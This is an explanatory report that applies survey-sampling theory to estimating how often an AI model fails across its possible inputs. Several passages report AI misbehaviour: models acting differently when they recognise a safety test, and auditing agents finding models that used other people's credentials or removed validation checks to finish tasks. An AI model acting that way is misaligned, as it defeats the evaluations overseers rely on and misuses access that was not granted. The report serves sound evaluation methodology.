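# Design-based and model-based inference about how an AI model behaves across its possible inputs

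## What is being inferred, and from what?

Design-based inference and model-based inference are two ways of justifying a statement about a whole population from observations of part of it. Survey statisticians developed both, mainly for populations of people, farms and businesses. The choice between them also arises when someone tests an AI model, such as a chatbot or a coding agent. The inputs an AI model could receive vastly outnumber those anyone can try, so a statement about how it behaves in general goes beyond the evidence and needs a justification. Design-based inference relies on random selection of the test inputs, while model-based inference relies on assumptions about how behaviour on the tested inputs relates to behaviour on the rest.

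*How we measure alignment*, a post OpenAI published on 3 December 2026, describes the practical problem. Alignment means the degree to which an AI model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI wants to know how far it can trust a model "across every situation it might encounter", but concedes that it cannot test this exhaustively. It relies instead on proxies: fixed sets of test tasks, observation during training and real use, and auditing agents that search for misbehaviour. All of them have gaps. A model may recognise a test task as artificial. Monitoring catches only failures that occur in the work being monitored and that the monitors can detect, and the company's internal use reflects its own researchers' habits. OpenAI considers how well such measurements carry over to unfamiliar situations a central research question, and statistics has a fairly exact vocabulary for part of that question.

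### Populations, frames and samples

A prompt is everything the AI model receives before it produces the output under study: the user's message, the developer's instructions, any earlier conversation and, for an agent, the results its tools return. Suppose an airline wants to know how often its chat assistant promises a refund that the fare rules exclude. The target population is the set of prompts the airline wants to draw a conclusion about, with a weight for each. This might be every message customers will send next quarter, weighted by how often it comes. Statistics Canada's *3.2 Sampling*, a teaching page on survey design, tells designers to specify the nature of the units, the place and the reference period, and the airline needs to specify these too.

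Next quarter's messages do not exist yet, so the airline uses last month's log as its frame, the list or procedure from which it can draw prompts with known probabilities. Coverage error arises when the frame omits part of the target population or includes things outside it. Statistics Canada's *Coverage and frames* calls these undercoverage and overcoverage. The log may lack customers who use a new phone app, and it may contain the airline's own test messages. In one of the page's examples, a survey of Canadians aged 15 and over leaves out the northern territories, full-time military personnel and some others, about 2% of the target population. Statistics Canada warns that the results then apply only to the people the survey could reach. The airline is in a worse position because it does not know how many messages its log is missing.

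The sample is the set of prompts that the airline runs through the assistant. An estimator is the rule that turns the results into a number, such as the share of sampled prompts that led to a wrong promise. Its bias is the difference between its average over all the samples the procedure could have produced and the true value. Its standard error measures how much the estimate would vary across those samples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the usual 95% confidence interval for AI tests, which runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If the estimator has no bias and the sample is reasonably large, about 95% of intervals built this way contain the true value.

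If 50 of 1,000 randomly drawn messages contain wrong promises, the estimated rate is 5%, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.6% to 6.4%. Drawing ten times as many messages would narrow the interval but not reduce the bias. If the log leaves out customers who use the app, and those customers ask different things, the larger sample would still estimate the rate for the wrong population.

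### The failure rate

Number the prompts in the target population from 1 to N and give prompt i the weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. An AI model usually produces its output partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a wrong promise on one occasion and not on the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the elicitation probability of a prompt as the probability that an output sampled for that fixed prompt shows the behaviour. Call it pᵢ. A grader, either a person or an automated system, decides whether an output counts. The failure rate is then

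F = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_N p_N

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimate the same kind of quantity, which they write as the probability that a prompt drawn from a stated input distribution produces the behaviour. They study AI models that always give their most likely output, so each pᵢ is either 0 or 1.

In a hypothetical case, 80% of the airline's messages concern baggage and never produce a wrong promise; 15% are ordinary refund requests, each with an elicitation probability of 0.1; and 5% concern missed connections, each with an elicitation probability of 0.7. The failure rate is 0 + 0.015 + 0.035, or 5%, and most of it comes from the missed-connection messages. If a storm raises the share of missed connections to 15% and baggage questions fall to 70%, the failure rate rises to 12%, even though the assistant has not changed. A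 failure rate depends on both the AI model and the population of inputs, so a figure reported without its population is incomplete.

### Two sources of chance

An estimate of F varies because a different draw would contain different prompts, and because the same prompts could produce different outputs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. Wang uses the law of total variance to show that the total variance is the variance of the elicitation probabilities across prompts plus the average variance of the outputs within a prompt.

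The distinction matters because running each prompt many times reduces the chance variation in the outputs but not in the choice of prompts. In the extreme case, the airline draws one message and runs it 1,000 times. If the message is a baggage question, the airline will see no wrong promises and will learn a good deal about that message but nothing about missed connections. The outputs would look the same whether every missed-connection message had an elicitation probability of 0 or 1. If the message is about a missed connection instead, the airline will find a rate of about 70%. An analyst who treated the 1,000 outputs as 1,000 separate prompts would then report 70% with a margin of 3 points, when the true rate is 5%. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers in this way because they are not independent draws.

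With a fixed budget of 1,000 outputs, the airline could divide them as follows (prompts drawn independently, using the invented numbers above):

| Different prompts | Outputs per prompt | Standard error of the estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 15.3 points |
| 10 | 100 | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.7 points |

The pattern follows from the variance of the estimate, which is (M × V_between + V_within) / T for T total outputs and M outputs per prompt. Here V_between is the variance across prompts and V_within is the average variance within a prompt. If prompts differ at all and using a new one takes no more resources than reusing one, the variance is smallest when each output comes from a different prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives a formula of the same form for a different quantity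 and reaches the same conclusion.

How wasteful it is to repeat questions depends on how their elicitation probabilities are distributed. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, to differences between questions. Asking each question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as a planned division of the same budget did. In a hypothetical case from Miller, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The outputs then contribute two thirds of the variance, and repetition can remove up to that much, so it is worthwhile once there are no more questions to add. When two AI models answer the same questions and the tester looks only at the difference between them, much of the variation in difficulty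 cancels, and Wang finds that noise in the outputs then typically makes up the larger part of the variance.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that governs how much outputs vary, also changes the probabilities being measured. Miller therefore advises against using it to reduce variation unless the low setting is itself the object of study. In one example, this change alone raises the average score from two thirds to three quarters.

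### Four different claims

The airline could make several similar-sounding statements based on its 50 wrong promises in 1,000 messages, but they would need quite different support.

The narrowest target of inference is the failure rate on this test set, meaning how often the assistant would fail if it answered the same 1,000 messages again. Because the prompts are fixed, the only uncertainty comes from randomness in the outputs. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, calls this quantity benchmark accuracy and distinguishes it from generalized accuracy, the performance across a wider universe of similar questions. Confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for the selection of questions. The difference between two AI models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

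Questions similar to those in a test may still be unlike the questions people ask, so the rate in expected use, which is F computed with the weights of real use, is a separate quantity. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared six AI models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in comparable situations from records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The test checked whether the models heeded warnings. All six succeeded less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

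Hsu and Arnesen attribute the result to what the AI models took the test to be about. The written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use. Attempts that identified the test's purpose correctly succeeded 61.3% of the time, but those that mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and six AI models is a small sample. Still, the result is not very surprising, because a staged situation and a real one are different prompts with different elicitation probabilities, even where a human reader would call them the same task. The test was still somewhat informative, since OpenAI reports that the AI models that scored better on it also tended to do better in real use.

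A company may care less about the rate than about the chance of at least one failure in n uses. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk and write it, for n prompts with one output each, as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If the n prompts are independent draws from the target population, and F is the probability that a single draw produces a failure, then the chance of at least one failure, before the prompts are drawn, is 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ. If F is one in 100,000, a test on 1,000 prompts will show no failures about 99% of the time, while a million uses will almost certainly contain at least one. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, while models in use receive billions of queries a day. Wu and Hilton give the rule of thumb that plain sampling can easily estimate a probability only when it is larger than about one over the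 number of samples.

Another possible claim is that the AI model never fails on any possible prompt. This claim does not depend on how prompts are weighted, because it requires pᵢ = 0 for every prompt, including those nobody is expected to send. A single counterexample therefore refutes it, and no number of clean results from a sample can establish it. Taken literally, it is probably false of most AI models that sample their outputs, since Jones and colleagues found that many prompts have small but non-zero elicitation probabilities, including prompts that the AI model usually refuses.

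Adversarial search is much more relevant to this claim than to the others. OpenAI's auditing agents found cases where AI models used other people's credentials to finish a task or removed validation checks that stood in the way. One such case is enough to show that the behaviour is possible. The cases don't show how often it occurs, because the agents were searching for them. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026), which reports on OpenAI's post, also notes that audit findings do not show how frequent a problem is in real operation.

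### Two justifications for the same number

The word "model" has two meanings in this report. An AI model is the system under test. A statistical model is a set of assumptions about how outcomes are distributed and related, which a statistician uses to predict unobserved outcomes. "Model-based" always refers to the statistical model, so testing an AI model on randomly drawn prompts may not involve any model-based inference.

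*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) describes design-based inference as treating the population as finite and fixed and the outcomes as fixed constants, so that all the randomness comes from the sampling design. The airline numbers the 400,000 messages in its log and uses a random number generator to pick 1,000, which gives each message an inclusion probability of 1 in 400. Unequal probabilities are also allowed, if weighting corrects for them. The standard error describes how the estimate would vary across the samples the generator could have drawn. For an AI model, the fixed constants are the elicitation probabilities, and the randomness of the outputs adds to the randomness from sampling. The airline doesn't have to assume that baggage questions resemble missed connections, or that one missed connection resembles another. It does need a sampling frame and a selection procedure that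 it actually carried out, and its conclusion applies only to the log.

Model-based inference puts a probability distribution on the outcomes themselves. Little (2022), in *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm*, describes the general version, in which the outcomes and the selection of units are both random variables and the statistician predicts the quantity of interest from their joint distribution. A much simpler version is common in AI testing. Miller, for example, supposes that the questions in a test came at random from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen super-population. If the airline has no random sample, only questions that its staff wrote, it can estimate a failure rate for each type of message and weight the rates by each type's share of the log. With rates of 0, 10% and 70%, this again gives 5%. The figure is sound if the assistant fails on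 the staff's questions about missed connections about as often as it fails on customers' own, but the airline cannot check this from the staff's questions alone. Little, who favours statistical models, sees this as a reason to sample at random anyway, since the statistician then does not have to model how the units were chosen.

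## How can random sampling justify a claim about prompts nobody tested?

In the 1930s statisticians were still arguing about whether a sample needed to be random. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, compared random sampling with purposive selection, in which the investigator picks units that together resemble the population. A commission of the International Statistical Institute had treated the two methods as about equally good. Neyman disagreed, and his reasons apply almost unchanged to choosing test prompts.

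His main example came from Italy, where the statisticians Gini and Galvani wanted to keep a sample of the 1921 census because the authorities planned to destroy the original sheets. They picked 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the sample matched the national averages on seven characteristics, including the birth rate. The sample matched those seven averages satisfactorily, but its averages for other characteristics often differed from the national ones. The distributions around the averages matched even less well, including those for the seven chosen characteristics.

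Gini and Galvani's estimates assumed that the characteristic they wanted to estimate was linearly related to the ones they had matched. Neyman plotted average income against the birth rate for the Italian districts and found that the relation was far from linear. He also built four artificial populations of nine districts each, one with a linear relation and three with increasingly nonlinear ones. For one sample of four districts, the error of Gini and Galvani's estimate grew from 0 to 2.14 as the relation became less linear, while the error of the estimate designed for stratified random sampling stayed at 0.08. Neyman accepted that purposive selection sometimes gives excellent results, but he objected that the investigator cannot tell when, because checking the assumption takes the sort of extensive enquiry that sampling was supposed to avoid.

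### Counting the possible samples

Random selection removes the need for such a hypothesis. Suppose a log holds 10,000 prompts and the AI model fails on exactly 1,000 of them. A tester draws 400 at random, so that every set of 400 is equally likely. Most of those sets contain close to 40 failures, and more than 95% contain between 28 and 52. These figures are the same whichever 1,000 prompts fail, whether the failures all involve one obscure point of tax law or have nothing in common.

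The tester does not need to know that there are 1,000 failures either. Whatever the number of failures in the log, about 95% or more of the possible samples have a failure share within 5 percentage points of the log's. A tester who always reports the sample share plus or minus 5 points will therefore be right in about 95% of draws or more. The outcomes are fixed and only the selection is random. The conclusion extends to the 9,600 untested prompts because every prompt had the same chance of entering the sample. Neyman reserved the word "representative" for methods with this kind of guarantee, which keeps the frequency of errors below a chosen level whatever the population is like.

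The guarantee has conditions, which concern the test procedure more than the AI model. The tester has to carry out the selection as planned and obtain a result for every prompt drawn. If long prompts time out and drop out of the results, the planned probabilities no longer describe the sample. The outcome for a prompt must not depend on which other prompts the tester drew, a condition that an agent with persistent memory could violate. The AI model must also behave on a prompt in the test as it would in use, so everything it receives, including what its tools return, has to be the same. The conclusion applies only to prompts in the frame.

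### Correcting for unequal chances

A tester often wants some prompts to have a better chance of selection than others, for instance those where a failure would do more harm. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave a general estimator for this situation. It divides each sampled outcome by the probability that the prompt had of entering the sample. Write yᵢ for the outcome on prompt i, πᵢ for its inclusion probability and wᵢ for its weight in the target population. The estimated failure rate is then

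F̂ = the sum, over the sampled prompts, of wᵢyᵢ / πᵢ

A prompt with an inclusion probability of 1 in 25 counts 25 times, once for itself and 24 times for prompts the tester left out.

The proof that this estimator has no bias is short. Let δᵢ equal 1 if prompt i enters the sample and 0 if it does not. The estimator becomes a sum over the whole frame:

F̂ = δ₁w₁y₁/π₁ + δ₂w₂y₂/π₂ + … + δ_N w_N y_N/π_N

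The yᵢ are fixed, and only the δᵢ change from one sample to another. The average of δᵢ over all possible samples is πᵢ, by the definition of an inclusion probability. Each πᵢ therefore cancels, and the average of F̂ is w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_N y_N, the true rate on the frame. The proof does not assume any relation between different prompts' outcomes, but it does require every πᵢ to be above zero, because a prompt that can never enter the sample contributes nothing to the average.

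If the AI model's outputs vary, the tester can add a second stage of sampling by running each selected prompt M times and letting yᵢ be the share of failures. Heckman's (2021) lecture slides on Sonya Sterba's 2009 article *Alternative model-based and design-based frameworks for inference from samples to populations* describe a conventional two-stage survey of drinking and driving, which draws schools first and then 20 students from each. A student's overall chance of selection is the product of the chances at the two stages. The second stage is simpler with an AI model, since the tester can generate as many outputs as the budget allows. For a given prompt, the expected share of failures is the elicitation probability pᵢ, so the expected value of F̂ is the failure rate F.

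### How far off the estimate is likely to be

An unbiased estimator can still be wildly wrong in a particular sample, so the tester also needs its variance. For a simple random sample of n prompts from a frame of N, all with equal weight, this is

Var(F̂) = (1 − n/N) × S²/n

where S² is the variance of the outcomes across the frame. When each outcome is simply a failure or a success, S² is very nearly F(1 − F), and the tester can estimate it from the sample. The size of the frame enters only through the factor 1 − n/N. With 4,000 prompts, the standard error is practically the same for a frame of a million as for a frame of a billion, provided the failure rate is the same.

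Random outputs add a second term, the average variance within a prompt divided by nM, which the factor 1 − n/N does not reduce.

Stratified sampling divides the frame into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. If stratum h makes up a share W_h of the frame and the tester draws n_h of its N_h prompts, the variance is

Var(F̂) = the sum, over the strata, of W_h² × (1 − n_h/N_h) × S_h²/n_h

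This formula includes only the variation within strata. If one topic produces most of the failures and forms its own stratum, it can no longer be over- or under-represented in the sample by chance. Neyman showed that, for a fixed total sample size, the variance is smallest when n_h is proportional to N_h × S_h, so larger and more varied strata get more of the sample. He also warned that allocating the sample using a bad guess of S_h can do worse than sampling each stratum in proportion to its size. In a survey of Polish workers that he advised on, researchers measured the variation in a preliminary sample of 235 small districts before drawing the full sample of 1,621.

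As a shortcut, testers often pick conversations at a fixed interval, such as every 250th in time order, from a random starting point. Each conversation then has an inclusion probability of 1 in 250, and the estimate is unbiased. But neighbouring conversations can never appear together, and Valliant (2025), in *Some History of Using Models in Survey Sampling*, points out that this rules out an unbiased estimate of the variance. In practice, analysts treat the list as if it were in random order. This is often harmless, but it is an assumption about the log that the sampling design does not justify.

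### A million logged conversations

Suppose a company's frame holds 1,000,000 logged conversations. A filter has marked 50,000 as sensitive, perhaps because they mention medication or self-harm, and the other 950,000 count as ordinary. Graders read 2,000 conversations drawn at random from each group and find 2 failures among the ordinary ones and 60 among the sensitive ones. The graders are judging replies already in the log, so every outcome is a fixed yes or no.

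An ordinary conversation had a 1 in 475 chance of selection and a sensitive one had a 1 in 25 chance. The two ordinary failures therefore represent 950 conversations, and the 60 sensitive ones represent 1,500. That makes an estimated 2,450 failures in the log, a rate of 0.245%. Dividing the 62 failures by the 4,000 conversations read would give 1.55%, more than six times as much. This unweighted rate is too high because half of the conversations read were sensitive, compared with one in 20 in the log.

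Putting the observed rates of 0.1% and 3% into the formula for stratified sampling gives a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. About 93% of the variance comes from the ordinary group, where the graders found only two failures. The standard error changes noticeably depending on how the graders divide their effort. The table assumes the observed rates are the true ones.

| Division of 4,000 conversations | Ordinary | Sensitive | Standard error, whole log | Standard error, sensitive group |
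|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample of the log | about 3,800 | about 200 | 0.078 points | 1.2 points |
| In proportion to group size | 3,800 | 200 | 0.077 points | 1.2 points |
| Equal numbers | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.070 points | 0.37 points |
| Neyman's rule | 3,115 | 885 | 0.061 points | 0.57 points |

Neyman's rule gives the most precise estimate for the whole log, but sampling equal numbers from each group gives a more precise estimate for the sensitive group. A company that cares mostly about sensitive conversations might reasonably choose equal numbers and accept a slightly less precise overall estimate.

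The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 0.11% to 0.38%. It is not trustworthy because it relies on the normal approximation, which assumes that estimates from repeated samples would follow a symmetrical bell curve. Estimates based on counts as small as two do not. For the ordinary group alone, the same method gives an interval from −0.04% to 0.24%, but a failure rate can't be negative. The upper end of the interval for the whole log is also too low. If the true rate among ordinary conversations were 0.3%, the rate for the whole log would be about 0.44%, well above the interval. Yet a sample of 2,000 ordinary conversations would still contain two or fewer failures about 6% of the time, so the data don't rule out that rate at the 95% level.

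A better method works directly with the probabilities of small counts. For proportions, Neyman refers readers to Clopper and Pearson, whose interval contains every rate at which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low. For two failures in 2,000, the upper end is the rate at which two or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which two or more would. The interval runs from about 0.012% to 0.36%, extending much further above the estimate of 0.1% than below it.

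The graders still need an interval for the whole log. A cautious solution is to calculate a 97.5% interval of this kind for each group, then average the two lower ends and the two upper ends separately, with weights of 0.95 and 0.05. At least one group interval will miss its true value in at most 5% of samples, so the combined interval contains the true value for the whole log in at least 95%. It runs from about 0.12% to 0.58%, which is wider than necessary but more fairly reflects how little can be inferred about 950,000 conversations from two failures.

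### Prompts that come in groups

So far, each conversation within a group entered the sample separately, but test prompts often come in families. A tester might select templates from a large library and fill in each one 20 times. One template might request a drug dose, with blanks for the drug and the patient's age. The model's results on 20 versions of the same template are likely to be similar, so they provide less information than results on 20 unrelated prompts.

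The intraclass correlation ρ measures this. It is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same template. Take k randomly drawn templates with m prompts each, and let σ² be the variance of a single outcome. The total for one template has a variance of mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², because each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of prompts adds a covariance of ρσ². Adding up k templates and dividing by the square of km, the total number of prompts, gives the variance of the mean:

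(σ²/km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, a term that the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965. It is the ratio of the variance to that of a simple random sample of the same size. This version assumes templates of equal size and a library much larger than the sample. With 100 templates, 20 prompts from each and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so the 2,000 prompts give about as much precision as 300 independent ones. If the failure rate is 3%, the standard error is about 0.99 points, compared with 0.38 for unrelated prompts. Filling in each template 2,000 times instead of 20 would reduce it only to 0.93, whereas drawing more templates would keep reducing it. Neyman gave similar advice about districts, saying that it is much safer to draw 3,000 small units than 30 large ones.

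In a design-based analysis, the tester treats each template's average as a single observation and measures how much the averages vary, without assuming a value for ρ. This works only if the templates were drawn at random. If the tester wrote 100 templates and used all of them, the results support a claim about those 100 only. For that narrower claim, the templates are strata, and differences between them no longer add to the variance.

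Repeated outputs from one prompt also form a group, with M outputs in place of m prompts. Here ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts. In the airline example, ρ is about 0.49, so running 100 messages ten times each gives a design effect of about 5.5, and the 1,000 outputs give about as much information as 180 independent ones.

### Basu's elephants

Basu (1971), in *The Circus Example*, attacked the theory with a story. A circus owner needs a rough estimate of the total weight of his 50 elephants and wants to weigh only one. Three years ago Sambo had the average weight, and the trainer thinks he still does, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this is not a random sample, and they compromise on a design that selects Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4,900. The design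 selects Sambo, and the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the herd's total weight is his weight times 100/99, or about the weight of one elephant. If it had selected the big elephant Jumbo, the estimate for the same 50 elephants would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

The estimator is unbiased. If every elephant weighs 4 tonnes, the herd weighs 200 tonnes. The estimate is about 4 tonnes with probability 0.99 and 19,600 tonnes with probability 0.01, which average to 200 when weighted by their probabilities. But *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011), a later commentary, points out that the estimate is far from the true weight in every possible sample.

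Defenders of design-based inference can fairly reply that lack of bias was never supposed to be enough. The standard error of this estimator is about 1,950 tonnes, almost ten times the weight of the herd, so the combination of design and estimator is bad by the theory's own standards. The design also fails Neyman's test, because in 99% of draws the owner learns only Sambo's weight and cannot calculate a useful interval that holds whatever the other elephants weigh.

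The choice of estimator also matters. Datta and Polson use Basu's example to compare Horvitz and Thompson's estimator with one by Jaroslav Hájek, which divides the weighted total by the sum of the design weights 1/πᵢ and multiplies by the number of units. With a sample of one elephant, the design weight cancels and the estimate is 50 times the elephant's weight, as the owner wanted. Hájek's estimator generally has a small bias, but this seems worth accepting here.

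Basu's story is still a partial objection to design-based inference, because a sensible design depends on some idea of what the outcomes will be. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator has low variance when the inclusion probabilities are roughly proportional to the outcomes, and Sambo's inclusion probability would have been suitable only if he weighed 4,851 times as much as each of the other elephants. Heckman, summarizing Sterba, similarly notes that sampling weights carry an implicit statistical model of how selection and outcomes are related. The model affects how precise the estimate is, but an unsuitable one doesn't introduce bias.

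The same thing can happen in AI testing with a design that doesn't look absurd. Suppose the graders had read 3,980 sensitive conversations and only 20 ordinary ones, because failures are more common in the sensitive group. With the same underlying rates, they would find no ordinary failures about 98% of the time and report a rate near 0.15%. The rest of the time, they would usually find one ordinary failure, which would count for 47,500 conversations and raise the estimate to about 4.9%. Over repeated samples, the estimates would average out to the true 0.245%, but the company would almost never see one close to it.

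### No single best estimator

Godambe (1955), in *A Unified Theory of Sampling From Finite Populations*, showed that a given design generally has no best unbiased estimator. *On UMV-estimators in survey sampling* (1973) states the theorem that, in general, no linear unbiased estimator of a population total has the smallest variance whatever the outcomes are. The exception is a design whose possible samples never partly overlap, such as taking every 250th conversation.

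The reason is easiest to see if the estimator may include a constant, which also removes the exception. Suppose a tester guesses every outcome in advance, adds up the guesses and uses the sample only to estimate their total error. This estimator is unbiased however poor the guesses are, and its variance is zero if they are all right. An estimator that was best for all possible outcomes would have to match this for every set of guesses, so its variance would always have to be zero, which is possible only if the whole frame is tested.

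Sarndal (1976), in *On Uniformly Minimum Variance Estimation in Finite Populations*, shows that the Horvitz-Thompson estimator has the smallest variance among unbiased estimators if the sample size is fixed and the estimator must ignore the labels, meaning which unit produced each result. Ignoring the labels is hard to justify for prompts, because the tester has the full text of every prompt in the frame and would lose useful information by not using it.

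The theory can still rule out some poor estimators. Roy and Chakravarti (1960), in *Estimating the Mean of a Finite Population*, cite proofs that the ordinary sample mean is inadmissible when the same unit can be drawn twice, meaning that some other estimator is never worse and sometimes better. But several reasonable estimators usually remain, so two competent analysts could report different intervals from the same sample. Ronald Fisher had already complained about this loss of uniqueness in the discussion of Neyman's paper, although he accepted its advice on sampling.

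All of these intervals remain valid despite Godambe's theorem. The theorem means that the design alone cannot determine which estimator to use, so the tester needs some expectation about where the failures are. It is wise to choose the estimator before seeing the results, because otherwise the tester could pick the one that gives the most favorable figure, and the stated error rate would no longer apply.

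### The sample actually drawn

A more fundamental complaint is that a 95% interval comes from a procedure that succeeds in 95% of possible samples, but the testers have only one sample. Neyman acknowledged that wrong statements are bound to occur, but wrote that "it is known how often they will happen in the long run". This is useful to a company that publishes hundreds of such intervals a year, because it limits the share that are wrong, but it is less helpful to someone who has to decide about one release from one sample.

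The complaint is strongest when the tester can see that the sample is unusual. In the airline's log, 5% of messages concern missed connections, so a random sample of 1,000 should contain about 50, but roughly 3% of samples contain 64 or more. Among samples with exactly 64, the estimated failure rate averages about 6.0% instead of the true 5%, and the usual 95% interval contains the true rate only about 87% of the time. Valliant presents this as a main reason for preferring model-based inference. He argues that, because samples can differ from the average one, the analysis should account for the composition of the sample actually drawn.

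Design-based inference can solve much of this problem. The airline can reweight the results by type of message, as it could with the questions its staff wrote. Statisticians call this post-stratification. Better still, the airline can stratify the sample by type from the start. Neither method helps with differences that the log does not record. If customers writing late at night send more confusing messages and the log has no times, the sample may contain too many late-night messages without anyone noticing.

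Kline and Masten (2025), in *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, work out how much random selection adds to what the data alone can establish. They deal mainly with experiments but extend the reasoning to units left out of a sample. In the example of the million conversations, the graders have seen 62 failures and have not read 996,000 conversations. From these counts alone, they know only that the log's failure rate lies between 0.006% (if none of the unread conversations failed) and 99.6% (if all of them did). Random selection made a large difference between the read and unread conversations improbable before the draw, but it does not narrow this range because it cannot guarantee that the two groups are similar.

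Kline and Masten calculate how improbable a difference of a given size was, allowing for every set of outcomes consistent with the data. They also argue that the resulting intervals can be read as Bayesian statements of how strongly to believe something about the case at hand, given any prior beliefs that keep the outcomes within known limits. If they are right, the complaint about repeated samples is weaker, though allowing for the worst case probably widens the intervals. The graders would still treat any outcome as possible for each unread conversation. To draw conclusions about those conversations from the text of the ones they read, they would have to assume that similar conversations tend to have similar outcomes.

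## How can a statistical model justify the same claim?

Richard Royall built a theory of sampling on assumptions of this kind. Brewer (2014), in *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling*, describes Royall's 1970 paper as a call to arms that considered the same issues as Neyman and reached the opposite conclusions.

Royall, in *The Model Based (Prediction) Approach to Finite Population Sampling Theory*, explains the idea with a sample of 32 American hospitals, for which he knows the number of beds and the number of patients discharged in a month. The sample has 3.1 discharges per bed, so he predicts about 1,240 discharges for an unobserved hospital with 400 beds. To estimate the total for all hospitals, he adds the discharges he has counted to 3.1 times the number of beds in the unobserved hospitals. The calculation does not use each hospital's chance of being sampled.

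### Observed plus predicted

Suppose an AI model has summarised 10,000 reports totalling 200,000 pages, and the company wants to know how many errors the summaries contain. Graders check the summaries of 100 reports, most of them long, which total 4,000 pages, and find 840 errors. Let Y_s be the number of errors in the checked summaries and Y_r the number in the unchecked ones. The total is T = Y_s + Y_r, and only Y_r is unknown.

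To predict Y_r, the company needs a link between the two groups. Royall's working model, translated to this case, is that a summary of a report with x pages has βx errors on average, with a variance of σ²x, and that the errors in different summaries are uncorrelated. Write X_s for the pages in the checked reports, X_r for those in the unchecked reports and X for all the pages. The natural estimate of β is b = Y_s/X_s, or 0.21 errors per page, and the estimated total is

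T̂ = Y_s + bX_r = 840 + 0.21 × 196,000 = 42,000

If the working model is right, no other unbiased linear estimator has a smaller variance. The error of the estimate is

T̂ − T = bX_r − Y_r

The 840 counted errors cancel, so the whole error comes from the prediction. It has two causes: b may differ from β, and the unchecked summaries will vary around their expected numbers of errors. Together they give

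Var(T̂ − T) = σ² × X_r × X / X_s

If σ² is 0.2, the standard error is 1,400, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 39,300 to 44,700.

Unlike a design-based standard error, this one treats the sample as fixed and averages over the errors the AI model might have made on these reports. Royall considers this an advantage because the result describes the sample the tester actually has. For example, the formula gives a smaller standard error when the tester checks long reports instead of short ones, because X_s is larger.

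Design-based statisticians thought an inference not based on random selection had no scientific basis. Royall quotes Alan Stuart, who wrote in 1962 that without random selection "the whole apparatus of inference from sample to population falls to the ground". Royall replies that scientists routinely fit regressions to data they did not select at random, and that the same rule would leave most of those regressions unjustified.

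He also argues that random selection isn't enough to justify the prediction, which depends on whether the observed and unobserved hospitals are alike. If the unobserved hospitals were in France, nobody would apply the American figure of 3.1 discharges per bed to them, even if a random draw had left them out.

### When the choice of prompts can be disregarded

The company in this example deliberately chose long reports, and its analysis ignored that choice. This is legitimate when selection is what statisticians call ignorable, meaning that the probability of choosing this particular sample does not depend on the unobserved outcomes, given the observed outcomes and the recorded features in the model. As Little explains in *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm*, the analyst can then work with the distribution of the outcomes alone. Otherwise, the analyst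 has to model the selection as well.

Choosing reports by length is ignorable here because the working model includes length. Selection would not be ignorable if the graders had picked summaries that looked careless at a glance. Those summaries probably contain more errors than others of the same length, and the log doesn't record what caught the graders' attention. Red-teaming, in which people try to make an AI model fail, has the same problem because testers choose prompts they expect to cause failures.

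Random sampling makes selection ignorable as long as the statistical model includes whatever determined the inclusion probabilities. Without random sampling, the analyst has to argue that selection is ignorable. The analyst can't check this from the sample, because ignorability concerns outcomes that nobody observed.

### The million conversations again

The graders in the earlier example read 2,000 ordinary and 2,000 sensitive conversations from a log of a million and found 2 failures among the ordinary ones and 60 among the sensitive ones. An analyst who assumed that every conversation has the same probability of failure would again estimate the unweighted rate of 1.55%, with a standard error of 0.19 points and a 95% interval from 1.17% to 1.93%. This interval is narrow, but it lies far above the design-based estimate of 0.245%.

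The mistake was to leave out the filter's mark, which affected both a conversation's chance of selection and its chance of failure. If the analyst instead gives each type its own failure rate, the 948,000 unread ordinary conversations contribute 948 predicted failures and the 48,000 unread sensitive ones contribute 1,440. With the 62 observed failures, the total is 2,450, or 0.245%. This is the same as the Horvitz-Thompson estimate, and the standard error is again about 0.07 percentage points.

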